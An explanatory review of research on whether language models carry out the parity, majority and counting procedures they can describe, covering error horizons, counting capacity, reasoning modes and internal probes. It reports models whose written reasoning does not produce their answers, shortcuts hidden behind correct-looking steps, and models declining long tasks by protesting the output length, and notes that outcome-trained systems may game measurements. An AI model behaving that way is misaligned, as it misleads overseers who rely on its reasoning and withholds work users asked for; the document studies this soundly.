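# Whether language models carry out the decompositions they can describe: parity, majority and counting

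## Parity, majority and counting, and what it means to carry out a decomposition

Counting, majority and parity are three small tasks on strings of zeros and ones. Counting means finding how many ones a string contains, majority means deciding whether more than half of its digits are ones, and parity means deciding whether the number of ones is odd. Each has a method that a child can learn in a few minutes. A language model (a neural network that continues text, of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) can often write out the method correctly and then give a wrong answer on a particular string. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the parity of 11000 wrong. These tasks are useful for studying this gap because every step and every answer has one right value, and because a tester can lengthen the string one digit at a time without changing the method.

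### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass every input through the same stack of layers, however hard the question is. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) treats a transformer as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns the most probable next one. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. To produce a longer text, the software around the network adds the new token to the sequence and runs the layers again.

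This loop makes possible written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text that a model produces before its answer and can read back while working. To calculate 23 × 17, an example from Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), a model can write 23 × 10 = 230, then 23 × 7 = 161, then 230 + 161 = 391, so that no single forward pass has to do the whole multiplication. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) compares the text, which serves as the model's memory, to the paper on which a person works out a sum.

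In one early test, the content of the intermediate text mattered more than its length. *Factored cognition*, by the research group EleutherAI, reports that GPT-3, a model from 2020, solved 66% of the simplest nested arithmetic problems when it wrote out the steps and 15% when it answered at once. When the direct version was padded with blank tokens to allow as many forward passes as the worked version, accuracy was 14%.

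Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 was an early example.

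### The three tasks and how they split

Write a string of n bits as x₁x₂…xₙ, where each bit is 0 or 1. Then:

count(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

majority(x) = 1 if count(x) > n/2, and 0 otherwise

parity(x) = count(x) mod 2 = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

Here "mod 2" means the remainder after division by two, and ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. A parity of 1 therefore means an odd number of ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 for even instead, so the convention matters when comparing results. A string of even length can have equal numbers of ones and zeros, in which case its majority is 0.

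The exact count of ones in a bit string determines both its majority and its parity. The string 11000 contains two ones, so its majority is 0 (two is less than half of five) and its parity is 0 (two is even).

A decomposition splits a task into smaller steps or subproblems whose results combine into the answer. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, separates decompositions that human designers specify in full from those that a model helps to create. Parity is easy for a designer to decompose. One method starts with a value of 0, reads the string from left to right, and flips the value at every 1. On 11000, the value after each bit is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the last value is the answer. The method takes five steps and requires the reader to remember one bit and a place in the string.

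The other method splits the string into pieces, finds the parity of each, and combines the parities with XOR. For example, 11000 splits into 11 and 000, which both have parity 0, and 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. The string can be split anywhere. Splitting it into 1 and 1000 gives two pieces with parity 1, and 1 ⊕ 1 is also 0. Each piece contributes a single bit, however long it is, and the pieces can be split further until only single bits remain.

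Majority cannot be computed from block results in the same way, because a block's majority does not include its margin. For example, if 110110000 is split into 110, 110 and 000, the block majorities are 1, 1 and 0, and the majority of those is 1. But only four of the nine bits are ones, so the correct answer is 0. Ones outnumber zeros by one in each of the first two blocks, while zeros outnumber ones by three in the third. A party can win most of the seats in an election with a minority of the votes for the same reason. The correct decomposition adds up the number of ones in each block, here 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and then compares the total with half the number of bits, 4.5.

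The faulty version is hard to catch by testing. It gets 458 of the 512 nine-bit strings right, or 89.5%. It fails only when the blocks contain 2, 2 and 0 ones, or 3, 1 and 1, in any order. A model could therefore score close to 90% by following the wrong procedure perfectly.

Majority and parity are more closely related than these examples suggest. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) defines parity using two majority questions, one nested inside the other. The first question, asked at each 1 in the string, is whether more than half of all the ones have appeared by that point. The second is whether the answer is yes at more than half of the ones, which is true exactly when the number of ones is odd. In 11000, the answer is no at the first 1, because one of two is only half, and yes at the second. One yes out of two is not a majority, so the parity is even. Transformers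 learn majority easily and parity with great difficulty, even though parity has a short definition in terms of majority.

Executing a stated procedure means performing its steps on a given input and taking the answer from them. *A Specification's Realm* (2025) notes that philosophers of computer science commonly require an algorithm's instructions to be explicit and precise enough for a person or a machine to follow without ingenuity. The running-value method for parity easily meets that standard, so when a model states the method and then fails, vague instructions are unlikely to be the reason.

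### What a score is worth

One simple rule answers with the first bit of a nine-bit string and ignores the other eight. Lecture notes titled *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) call such a rule a dictator, after the voting scheme in which one voter decides everything. For majority, the rule is right whenever at least four of the other eight bits match the first. That happens in 163 of their 256 possible arrangements, so the rule is right on 63.7% of random strings. For parity, it is right on 50%, the same as random guessing.

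Knowing more of the bits helps predict majority, but it doesn't help predict parity until every bit is known. Someone who knows eight of the nine bits can determine majority unless those eight are tied, and by guessing on ties will be right 86.3% of the time. The same person can only guess at parity, because the missing bit is as likely to flip the answer as to leave it unchanged. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) explains that, more generally, no weighted sum of functions that each depend on fewer than n bits can approximate parity better than chance.

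| Rule, on random nine-bit strings | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Copy the first bit | 63.7% | 50.0% |
| Solve the task for the first three bits only | 71.5% | 50.0% |
| Solve the task for the first eight bits only | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| Solve three blocks of three, then combine the block answers (by vote for majority, by exclusive-or for parity) | 89.5% | 100% |

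The usual measure of this difference is sensitivity, the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped individually. For parity, it always equals the string's length. Kövér and colleagues explain that for majority, only nearly balanced strings have any sensitive bits. Of the 512 nine-bit strings, 252 contain four or five ones and have five sensitive bits each, and the other 260 have none. The nearly balanced share shrinks as strings get longer, to about 16% at 101 bits.

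A model that always overcounts the ones in a string by one will get every parity wrong. On random nine-bit strings, it will still get majority right about three-quarters of the time, because the error changes the answer only when the true count is four.

Chance accuracy depends on the set-up. For exact counts on nine random bits, always guessing four is right 24.6% of the time. For majority on ten bits, always answering 0 scores 62.3% because ties count as 0. A score of 80% on majority is therefore compatible with a model that never carried out the steps, while 80% on parity over long random strings would be hard to explain unless the answers depended on every bit. A model could have memorised the answers for short strings, since there are only 32 strings of five bits. A correct parity answer also does not show that the steps were right, because two wrong flips cancel out.

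### From a wrong answer to its cause

Suppose a model returns 1 for the parity of 11000. Before anyone can say what went wrong, there are four things to find out:

- Can the model state the procedure?
- Does it begin the procedure on this string?
- Are the steps it performs right?
- Does its answer follow from those steps?

A model that can state a method may still fail to carry it out. Zhang asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both long superseded, whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and both wrongly chose 9.11. When asked how to compare decimals, both gave a correct method, and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked through the same pair as a teaching example.

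A grader can tell whether a model began the procedure only if the model wrote out its steps, which the grader can then check one at a time. Many tests ask only for the answer, and whatever happened inside the forward pass leaves no text to inspect. In its GPT-3 experiment, EleutherAI separately counted outputs that had unreadable steps or the wrong number of steps, and individual steps that were incorrect. The first kind of error rose from 4.5% of outputs on the simplest problems to 46% on the most deeply nested. EleutherAI attributed most of these errors to unbalanced brackets, so the figure combines garbled notation with missing steps. Parity has no brackets, which makes a missing step easier to identify.

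The answers to the four questions separate three kinds of failure, and all three can end in the same wrong 1.

The model may have taken a shortcut, which skips required steps and gives the right answer only on some inputs. For example, copying the first bit of 11000 gives 1, but the string's parity is 0. Networks learn such shortcuts partly because training has trouble reaching functions as sensitive as parity. A model can also write out the correct steps and still use a shortcut for its answer, as when it writes the running parities 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and then answers 1.

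A model may also under-execute, which means it produces fewer steps than the procedure requires before it answers or stops. For example, it might write 1 for the first bit, add "and so on", and report 1 as its answer. Under-execution also includes cases where the model gives no answer and instead produces a sample of the output or a statement that the string is too long.

The third possibility is that the model carries out the decomposition but makes a mistake. It reads all five bits, fails to flip at the second, and writes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The answer follows from the steps, but one step is wrong. A grader who compares this list with the true one, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, will record four errors, while a grader who checks each entry against the one before it will record only the missed flip.

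In some tasks, a wrong answer can suggest its cause. Sato gives the example of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which answered 1006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986. The last digit is right and the error is exactly 20, which Sato reads as a carrying mistake by a model that has learned the rules of multiplication. A much smaller model in the same family answered 2 for 1 × 1, which looks more like confusion about the task. These readings are plausible, but the prompt asked only for the number, so there was no working to confirm them. A parity error gives no such hint because only one wrong answer is possible.

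### Declining a long procedure is not a safety refusal

Researchers also use "refusal" to mean a model's rejection of a request that it ought not to fulfil. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sort refusals into two broad groups: "should not" refusals, which concern matters such as legality, hazardous information and privacy, and "cannot" refusals, which concern missing skills, missing information, or a kind of output the system can't produce. A request for the parity of a thousand bits raises none of the "should not" concerns.

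A model's statement that a task is too long is weak evidence that it can't do the task. In *The refusal problem in large language models*, the blogger Goedecke describes asking ChatGPT 4o for the number of letters in the French name of every integer from 0 to 1,000. The model protested at the amount of output or supplied only a sample. Yet it handled ten or twenty numbers without trouble, and it would work through the whole range in blocks if the user kept typing "continue". A tester who counts such refusals as wrong answers can't tell whether the model was unable to do the task or only declined to do it all at once.

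### Why people ask

Interest in the question comes largely from proposals to supervise the steps AI systems take. The research organisation Ought explored one such proposal, factored cognition, which breaks sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to up to 100 fast copies of themselves, each also with 15 minutes. If every copy then had 100 assistants of its own, which problems would remain out of reach?

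Process supervision applies the same idea to training. People check or reward the reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, the final result. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two reasons to prefer it. Some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, have no outcomes to check within a useful time, and a system that learns only from measured outcomes may learn to game the measurement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists rewarding correct steps among the approaches to overseeing systems whose outputs people can no longer judge directly.

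The scheme assumes that the model performs the steps and that its answer comes from them. A slip does limited damage, since a supervisor who reads the steps can find it. If the model stops early, the supervisor has no steps to check for the rest of the problem. A shortcut behind correct-looking steps is worse, because the supervisor approves work that did not produce the answer. Counting ones is very different from the scientific literature reviews that Ought had in mind, but anyone can prove that the decomposition for parity is correct, while nobody can be sure of this for a literature review. If a model fails to follow the parity decomposition, the fault therefore cannot lie in the plan.

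## How far current models count, with and without written reasoning

GPT-5.2's mistake on 11000 came out of a search for the smallest problem that the model gets wrong. Sato fixes a model, a task and a prompt, makes the model always pick its most probable next token, and works upwards through every instance of each size. The zero-error horizon is the last size before the first mistake:

horizon = the largest n such that the model answers every instance of size n or smaller correctly

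For parity, size means the length of the string. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 strings of one to four bits correctly but wrongly gave 1 for 11000, so its horizon is 4. Its horizon for deciding whether a string of round brackets is balanced is 10. It accepted a string of eleven brackets as balanced, though no string of odd length can be. In multiplication, it got every pair of numbers up to 126 right, then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, 100 too low.

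A single mistake can set the horizon, so the horizon doesn't show how common mistakes are. GPT-5.2 would have a parity horizon of 4 whether it missed one of the 32 five-bit strings or half of them. The horizon also depends on how the prompt is worded. Qwen2.5-14B had multiplication horizons between 26 and 43 under five prompts that all asked for only the number.

GPT-5.2's instruction for multiplication was "Answer with only the integer." Sato supplies the parity and bracket tests as commands for readers to copy, and the paper's text doesn't specify a reasoning setting for either. If the parity command also required only the answer, GPT-5.2 could not write down the running value. Its error would then show how the network performs without written steps, but not whether the model can follow the method when allowed to write them. Sato did test the reasoning version, GPT-5.2-Thinking, through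 the web interface in January 2026, but only on brackets. The model often called the unbalanced string balanced, though Sato doesn't report the number of attempts.

### Counting identical letters

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) reports a much larger test of counting alone. The model sees a row of identical letters (a, a, a, and so on) and has to say how many there are, with the instruction "Return only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation." Dai and Fan tested 205 models without tools, many of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements. Each measurement began with one letter and added one at a time. The model had one attempt at each length, and only the exact number was counted as correct.

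The first wrong answer turned out to be a poor guide to where counting stops. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model gave an exact count at some length beyond its first mistake. Dai and Fan therefore define counting capacity as the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. To find it, they cut the record of n attempts after some length τ. Let c₁ be the number of exact answers up to the cut and c₂ the number beyond it, so that the success rates on the two sides are p₁ = c₁/τ and p₂ = c₂/(n − τ). The log-likelihood of the record is then:

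ℓ(τ) = c₁ ln p₁ + (τ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − τ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The capacity is the value of τ that maximizes this quantity while p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. The cut is valid only if it fits better than a single constant success rate by more than ln n. For example, a model that is right at every length up to 89 except 37, and wrong at every length from 90 to 110, has a zero-error horizon of 36 and a capacity of 89.

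A model is unlikely to reach a high capacity by guessing. If it picked at random among four values around the true number, it would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right on more than half of 49 lengths.

Every model whose test ended in wrong answers lost count well before the ceiling of 3,000 letters. The median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. In another 38 measurements, the model ran out of tokens before it miscounted, which gives only a lower bound on its capacity. The median rose only from 35 for the four models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the amount of text a typical model accepts grew about 80-fold. Some newer models do much worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, only to about 157.

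In the models that Dai and Fan retested, accuracy fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% as the length increased by about a tenth of the model's capacity. In five further tests of GPT-5.2, its capacity was always between 152 and 159. The drop occurs at nearly the same length each time, which is consistent enough to identify a model. When Dai and Fan tested eight differently named Claude models sold by a reseller, all eight stopped counting correctly between 460 and 480 and gave nearly identical wrong answers. The reseller later confirmed that all eight names referred to the same model. Results vary more in tests that start from short lengths, so a difference of 20 or 30% between two models may not be meaningful.

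Past the boundary, the wrong answers follow patterns. Some are off by one to five letters, some are off by about 50 or 100, and others are round numbers whatever the true count. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond the boundary, 32 were exactly 100 too low. The model still made this error when it had to write the number in English words or as separate digits, so the error did not arise in writing the final answer. It could still have arisen in the reasoning the model does before it answers.

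A counting procedure should work equally well on any symbol, but how far these models can count depends partly on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 counted letters up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. The same change barely affected Gemini 3.7 Flash. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the row, the model accounted for 77% of the variance in log capacity and the way of writing the row for 6%. Capacity therefore depends mostly on the model, though some pairings of model and symbol are large exceptions.

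It is uncertain whether the limit matters outside counting. Dai and Fan compared capacity with scores on 66 benchmarks and found that it was most closely related to the time horizon from the research organisation METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for general capability, and it remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of benchmarks compared. But it is based on 24 models, and adding capacity to a general index did not reliably improve predictions of the time horizon. They suggest only as a hypothesis that long tasks depend on whatever ability counting measures.

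### Reasoning on and off

Many current models can run with or without written reasoning, so the two modes can be compared within the same network. Dai and Fan found 77 models in which reasoning could verifiably be switched off. The median change in capacity from switching it on was zero, and the median model used 224 times as many tokens.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
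|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | 36 | at least 96 |

With written reasoning, half of the models changed by no more than a few letters, but seven gained more than half their capacity and two lost more than a third. The largest gains came from DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 letters without reasoning and reached 70 to 85 with it. Sixteen of the 77 models had run out of tokens while reasoning, so Dai and Fan retested them with four times the allowance (32,768 tokens). The retest raised the median change from zero to one letter, but ten of the sixteen still gave only a lower bound. Eight of those ten used the whole allowance on rows of 40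 to 100 letters, roughly ten times as many tokens as writing out a numbered list would need.

Dai and Fan also read the reasoning behind 697 wrong answers. Nearly all of it included a correct counting rule, but in 434 cases the answer did not follow from the written steps.

| What the reasoning contains | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Repeated recounts until the tokens run out | 140 |
| A numbered list that stops at a round total | 125 |
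| A numbered list that runs past the true end | 96 |
| Counting in groups, with the last group the wrong size | 95 |
| A number named at the start, then checks that agree with it | 57 |
| A correct formula applied to a quantity never measured | 56 |
| An answer that never reaches the reply | 55 |
| A description of counting with no counting in it | 47 |
| A count of the model's own inaccurate copy | 26 |

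A typical formula is that the number of items equals the number of commas plus one. This decomposition is valid, but it fails because the model guesses the number of commas. The 95 answers with a final group of the wrong size are much closer to ordinary slips, since the model counted in groups and went wrong at the end.

Models can also answer correctly without a complete count. One model with a capacity of 132 gave up its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was correct. Of 80 correct answers beyond a model's capacity, 30 included no enumeration.

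This evidence is limited because some providers release only a paraphrase of a model's reasoning, and even the full text may not reflect what the network computes. A language model also helped sort the examples, using fixed rules. Still, anyone who reads the reasoning can see that it often leaves out steps and contains no usable count.

### Why notes help with some long tasks

Dai and Fan argue that reasoning has so little effect on the median because a language model can't tick off each item in its input as it counts, the way a person can. It can only add text after the input. If it writes "40" partway through counting a row of identical letters, nothing in the row shows which letter was the fortieth, so the model has to count to forty again before it can continue.

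They checked the explanation by giving three models long tasks in which every step has a name. In a pointer chain, each line links one word to another, and the model has to follow the links to the end. Claude Sonnet 5, which loses count at 89 letters, followed chains of about 300 links. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a counting capacity of 115, ran a four-state automaton through 320 input words with 97% accuracy. In these tasks the model can write down the current word or state and look up the next step by name. Length alone therefore doesn't prevent these models from carrying out a procedure.

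A copying test fits the explanation less well. Dai and Fan had two models copy the row exactly. Claude Sonnet 5 copied correctly up to 448 letters, five times its counting capacity, and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 420, which is 1.2 times its own. Dai and Fan argue that copying lets a model find its place again at each new letter. But the letters are equally alike in both tasks, so it isn't clear why copying should make this easier. It is also puzzling that Claude Sonnet 5 can copy 400 letters but can't number them as it goes.

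### What this implies for parity and majority

Bit strings fall somewhere between a row of identical letters and a chain of named links in how easily a model can keep its place. In a string of a hundred ones, no stretch can be told apart from another of the same length, while a random string has unique stretches if they are long enough. In 100 random bits, about four pairs of ten-bit stretches match on average, but the sixteen-bit stretches are all different about 95% of the time. A model that copies out the string in long pieces can therefore usually find its place again.

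Computing parity from left to right also requires tracking very little, only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Tracking swaps is a similar task. If two cups trade places at every 1 and stay put at every 0, the final position of a ball under one of them gives the parity. Dai and Fan tested a version with four objects. Reasoning improved swap tracking in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, while median counting capacity in the comparison rose by a factor of only 1.07.

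If their explanation is right, reasoning should help far more with the parity of a random string than with counting identical letters, and the parity of an all-ones string should remain hard even with reasoning. They did not test parity, so this is a prediction. A simple test would compare random and all-ones strings of the same length, with reasoning on for both.

Without written reasoning, models seem to find it harder to count items in mixed strings than in uniform ones. Dai and Fan placed a target item among other items and asked six open models for an immediate count. Accuracy was between 10% and 48%, at counts that the same models handled easily in rows of identical letters. Reasoning may remove much of the difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before answering, counted a chosen digit scattered among other digits up to 326, compared with 352 for identical letters.

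GPT-5.2 shows the same contrast, though less clearly. With reasoning off, it counts 113 identical letters, but its parity horizon is 4. The two measures treat errors differently, since one wrong answer among 32 strings ends the parity horizon, while counting capacity is not affected by an isolated error. The model's mistake on 11000 may be an isolated error.

A model that miscounts can still get the parity right, because an error of exactly 100 doesn't change whether a number is odd or even. When asked for only the last digit of the count, which determines parity, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right in 233 of 240 attempts on rows of up to 479 letters, well beyond its capacity. But this test used only odd lengths, so "odd" was always the right answer, and the result is weak evidence of how well the model can determine parity.

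The evidence on majority is indirect, since neither Sato nor Dai and Fan tested it. Their results suggest that a model could do well at majority even when its count is slightly off, because a small miscount matters only when the string is nearly balanced. On random 101-bit strings, always overcounting the 1s by one would make about 8% of the majority answers wrong.

### A count inside the network

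A wrong answer might mean that the network never represented the count, or that it represented the count but did not output it. Dai and Fan looked for the count inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At several layers they fitted a linear readout, the weighted sum of the network's internal values that best predicts the true count, and tested it on rows not used for fitting.

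Within the range that the models count correctly, the readout from early layers, rounded to a whole number, was exact 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, that share was 20 to 50 percentage points lower. Beyond that range, the early readout still rose as letters were added, though more slowly, while the last-layer readout fell in all six models. So the early layers keep some information about the growing count that doesn't reach the output.

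No layer gave the exact count beyond the capacity, so these results don't establish that the models represent the correct count internally but fail to output it. A readout also shows only that an outside observer can extract a number, which the network may not use. When Dai and Fan altered the readable value at the last position of the prompt, the answer almost never changed.

Shifting the value at every letter in the row, from the middle layers onwards, did change the reported count in three of the six models. In a further experiment, a model's internal values for the last eight to twelve letters of one row were copied into another row. The model then continued counting from the first row's total, doing so exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. This is better evidence of a working count than the readouts are, because it changes the model's answer. In these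 models at least, a running total builds up along the row, and the model fails when the later layers can no longer turn it into an exact number.

### When the things counted have names

Identical letters are an artificial case. Lists of distinct items ought to be easier if the difficulty is a lack of landmarks, because a model that has counted "Lisbon" can find it again. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) introduces WhatCounts, a benchmark that uses such lists. Each list contains cities, chemicals, people's names, addresses, phone numbers or emojis, with no duplicates and a vertical bar between items. The benchmark measures the gap between a model's accuracy on its best and worst categories.

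| Model | Gap between best and worst category |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 points |
| Kimi K2 | 6 points |

The headline figure of more than 40 points therefore comes from one model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The smaller gaps may be largely noise. All of the reported gaps are multiples of one eightieth, which suggests 80 lists per category. At that sample size, a model that is right half the time would show a gap of about 14 points by chance across six equally difficult categories. The gap for o3 is far too large to be explained by chance.

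Ríos-García and colleagues ruled out several simple causes of the gap between categories. For o3, the gap hardly changed when the prompt named the separator or when tags marked the beginning and end of each item, and it remained when lists from different categories had the same number of tokens. Scrambling the tokens inside each item, which removes much of the meaning but doesn't change the number of items, changed the results substantially. They conclude that language models approximate algorithms instead of carrying them out, and that the quality of the approximation depends on the material. The evidence for o3 supports this well, because a correct count doesn't depend on what the items refer to.

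Greater reasoning effort made little difference to o3's accuracy, and the gap between categories tended to grow. This is some evidence against the landmark explanation, under which we would expect steady gains on lists of distinct names. The test isn't decisive, because o3 reasons at every setting and the comparison has no run without reasoning. Giving models a tool for running code raised accuracy, but the gap grew there too.

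Further training can also easily change which categories a model counts well or badly. Ríos-García and colleagues compared versions of one 13-billion-parameter model further trained on different collections of 60,000 examples, none about counting. Each version had its own strong and weak categories. A developer who has checked that a model counts addresses correctly would need to check again after the next round of training.

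### Words in a paragraph and letters in a word

Counting scattered items in ordinary text is closer to counting ones in a bit string, since the model must skip most of the text. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count particular words or one particular letter in Wikipedia paragraphs. They gave each model five attempts at a problem and treated it as solved if any attempt was correct. This measure is generous, because a model that gets each attempt right 30% of the time would solve 83% of the problems.

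Every model except OpenAI's o1 failed most of the letter-counting problems. On the shorter paragraphs, o1 solved every problem and the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, solved 30%. DeepSeek-R1 solved only 5%, although it is a reasoning model. The models were better at counting words. With one word to count in a short paragraph, every model solved at least 95% of the problems. With six words to count at once in a longer paragraph, GPT-4o dropped to 30% and DeepSeek-R1 to 35%, while o1 stayed at 95%. o1 fell below 40% only when it had to count three or more words in a much longer text. All of these models are now old, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how well current models count.

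Malek and colleagues attribute failures in word counting to overlooked words and the difficulty of keeping several totals at once. They also list educated guessing among the reasons for failure across their tasks, but the guesses they describe come from logic puzzles, where models looked for quick ways to eliminate options, and from travel planning, where models tried a few routes and declared the problem impossible. Their work is therefore not evidence that models guess when they count.

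*LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tested whether models could count a given letter in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o was correct for 82.4% of the words, and the open models of the time for between 27% and 61%. The models did no better when Xu and Ma split the words so that each letter was its own token. This is evidence against the usual explanation for such errors, including GPT-4o's miscount of the r's in "strawberry", which is that a model receives a word as one or two tokens and not as separate characters.

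Comparing how well models count words and letters can't settle the dispute, because a paragraph contains several times as many letters as words, and usually more occurrences of the chosen letter than of the chosen word. Letter counting would therefore be harder even for a model that read one character at a time.

Written reasoning worked on single words. Xu and Ma report that GPT-4o solved all of their counting tasks perfectly once it reasoned before answering. A ten-letter word is short enough to spell out with a number beside each letter, but numbering every letter in a paragraph takes hundreds of steps.

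## First explanation: a single forward pass favours shortcuts

A model that has to answer at once can't number items as it goes. It must process the whole string in one forward pass, which has the same number of layers regardless of the string's length. The running-value method for parity takes one step per bit, each depending on the one before, so a long enough string needs more steps than the layers allow and requires a method that processes many bits in parallel. Exact parallel methods exist for counting, majority and parity, but according to the first explanation, training produces approximate ones more easily. A model could then describe the running-value method, having read about it many times, and still get the parity of 11000 wrong because its forward pass uses a different method.

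*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) makes the point about depth with the string aababaa. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, can raise a stored counter at every "a". A transformer processes all seven positions at once and passes results only from one layer to the next, so a counter that rises by one per layer can't exceed the number of layers. This argument rules out counting one symbol at a time, but a transformer doesn't have to count that way.

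### Averaging the bits

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention lets a position take in values from other positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately. Attention gives every position j a score sⱼ, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

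If all the attention scores are equal, every weight is 1/n and the output is count(x)/n. One layer is therefore enough to compute majority at any length, by comparing the output with one half. For 110110000 the output is 4/9, or about 0.44, so the answer is 0.

Parity can start from the same average, but it is harder to compute because the answer switches at every possible value. With nine bits, those values are 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1. One solution uses a separate unit for each threshold. The first unit is on if the count is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on. Adding the odd-numbered units and subtracting the even-numbered ones gives the parity, so a count of four gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The depth stays the same for any length, but a string of n bits needs n units with thresholds only 1/n apart. A small error in the average can therefore reverse the parity, though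 it would not change the majority for most strings.

Sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, measures this difference. Averaged over all nine-bit strings, it is 9 for parity and 2.46 for majority. For 101-bit strings, the averages are 101 and about 8.

Copying the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. The faulty method for majority, a vote among three blocks of three bits, has an average sensitivity of 2.25, slightly less than majority itself. A network biased towards low-sensitivity functions can therefore answer most majority questions correctly with the wrong method. The same is not true of parity, because no low-sensitivity function approximates it closely.

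### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

Flipping one bit in a string of n bits changes an evenly weighted average by 1/n. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) shows that, under the paper's assumptions, later layers can magnify this change only by a factor that doesn't grow with the string. Two long strings that differ in one bit therefore produce almost the same output, although their parities are opposite, and the network's confidence in either answer approaches 50% as strings get longer. This rarely affects majority, because few long strings are balanced closely enough for one flip to change the answer.

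A transformer can have low confidence in an answer and still be right. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity correctly at every length. Its first layer averages the bits, which gives the number of 1s divided by the string's length, n. Each position also has its own place number divided by n, and the two values match at only one position. The second layer detects whether that position is odd or even. In 110110000 the count is 4, so the match is at position 4, which is even, and the parity is 0. Since the signal comes from one position among n, it weakens as the string grows, but layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a layer's values, can restore its strength.

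A transformer can therefore represent parity. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin asked whether training is likely to learn it. They proved that the parameters that make a transformer sensitive to many input bits sit at isolated points, so a slight change to them ruins the result, especially when the strings are long. Training makes small adjustments and tends to settle in broad regions where neighbouring parameters do almost as well. The functions in those regions have low sensitivity.

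All of this concerns long strings, so it doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 got 11000 wrong. With five bits, one flip changes the average by a fifth, and a large network could memorise the answers. If the first explanation is right about this case, the cause must be training. Perhaps ordinary text contains too few parity questions to teach the network to do better than a rough guess, but nobody has shown this for GPT-5.2.

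Training can also find a different solution for majority from the one a theorist would write down. In one experiment, researchers used Adam to train a transformer with a single attention layer and no information about position on 11-bit strings. Such a network could compute majority by attending equally to every bit and checking whether the proportion of ones exceeds one half. In all ten runs, the trained network scored 100% on 301-bit strings, but it never used equal attention. Instead, ones gave more weight to other ones, and zeros to other zeros. This still works because the network treats ones and zeros symmetrically, so its answer switches where the two are equally common.

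With a simpler algorithm that lacked that adaptation, the same network performed at chance. When the experimenters trained on even-length strings, about 22% of which were ties labelled 0, accuracy averaged 71%. Leaving the ties out raised it to 96%. So training can find an exact method for majority that nobody designed, but whether it does depends on details that have little to do with the difficulty of the task.

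### Exact methods that need few layers

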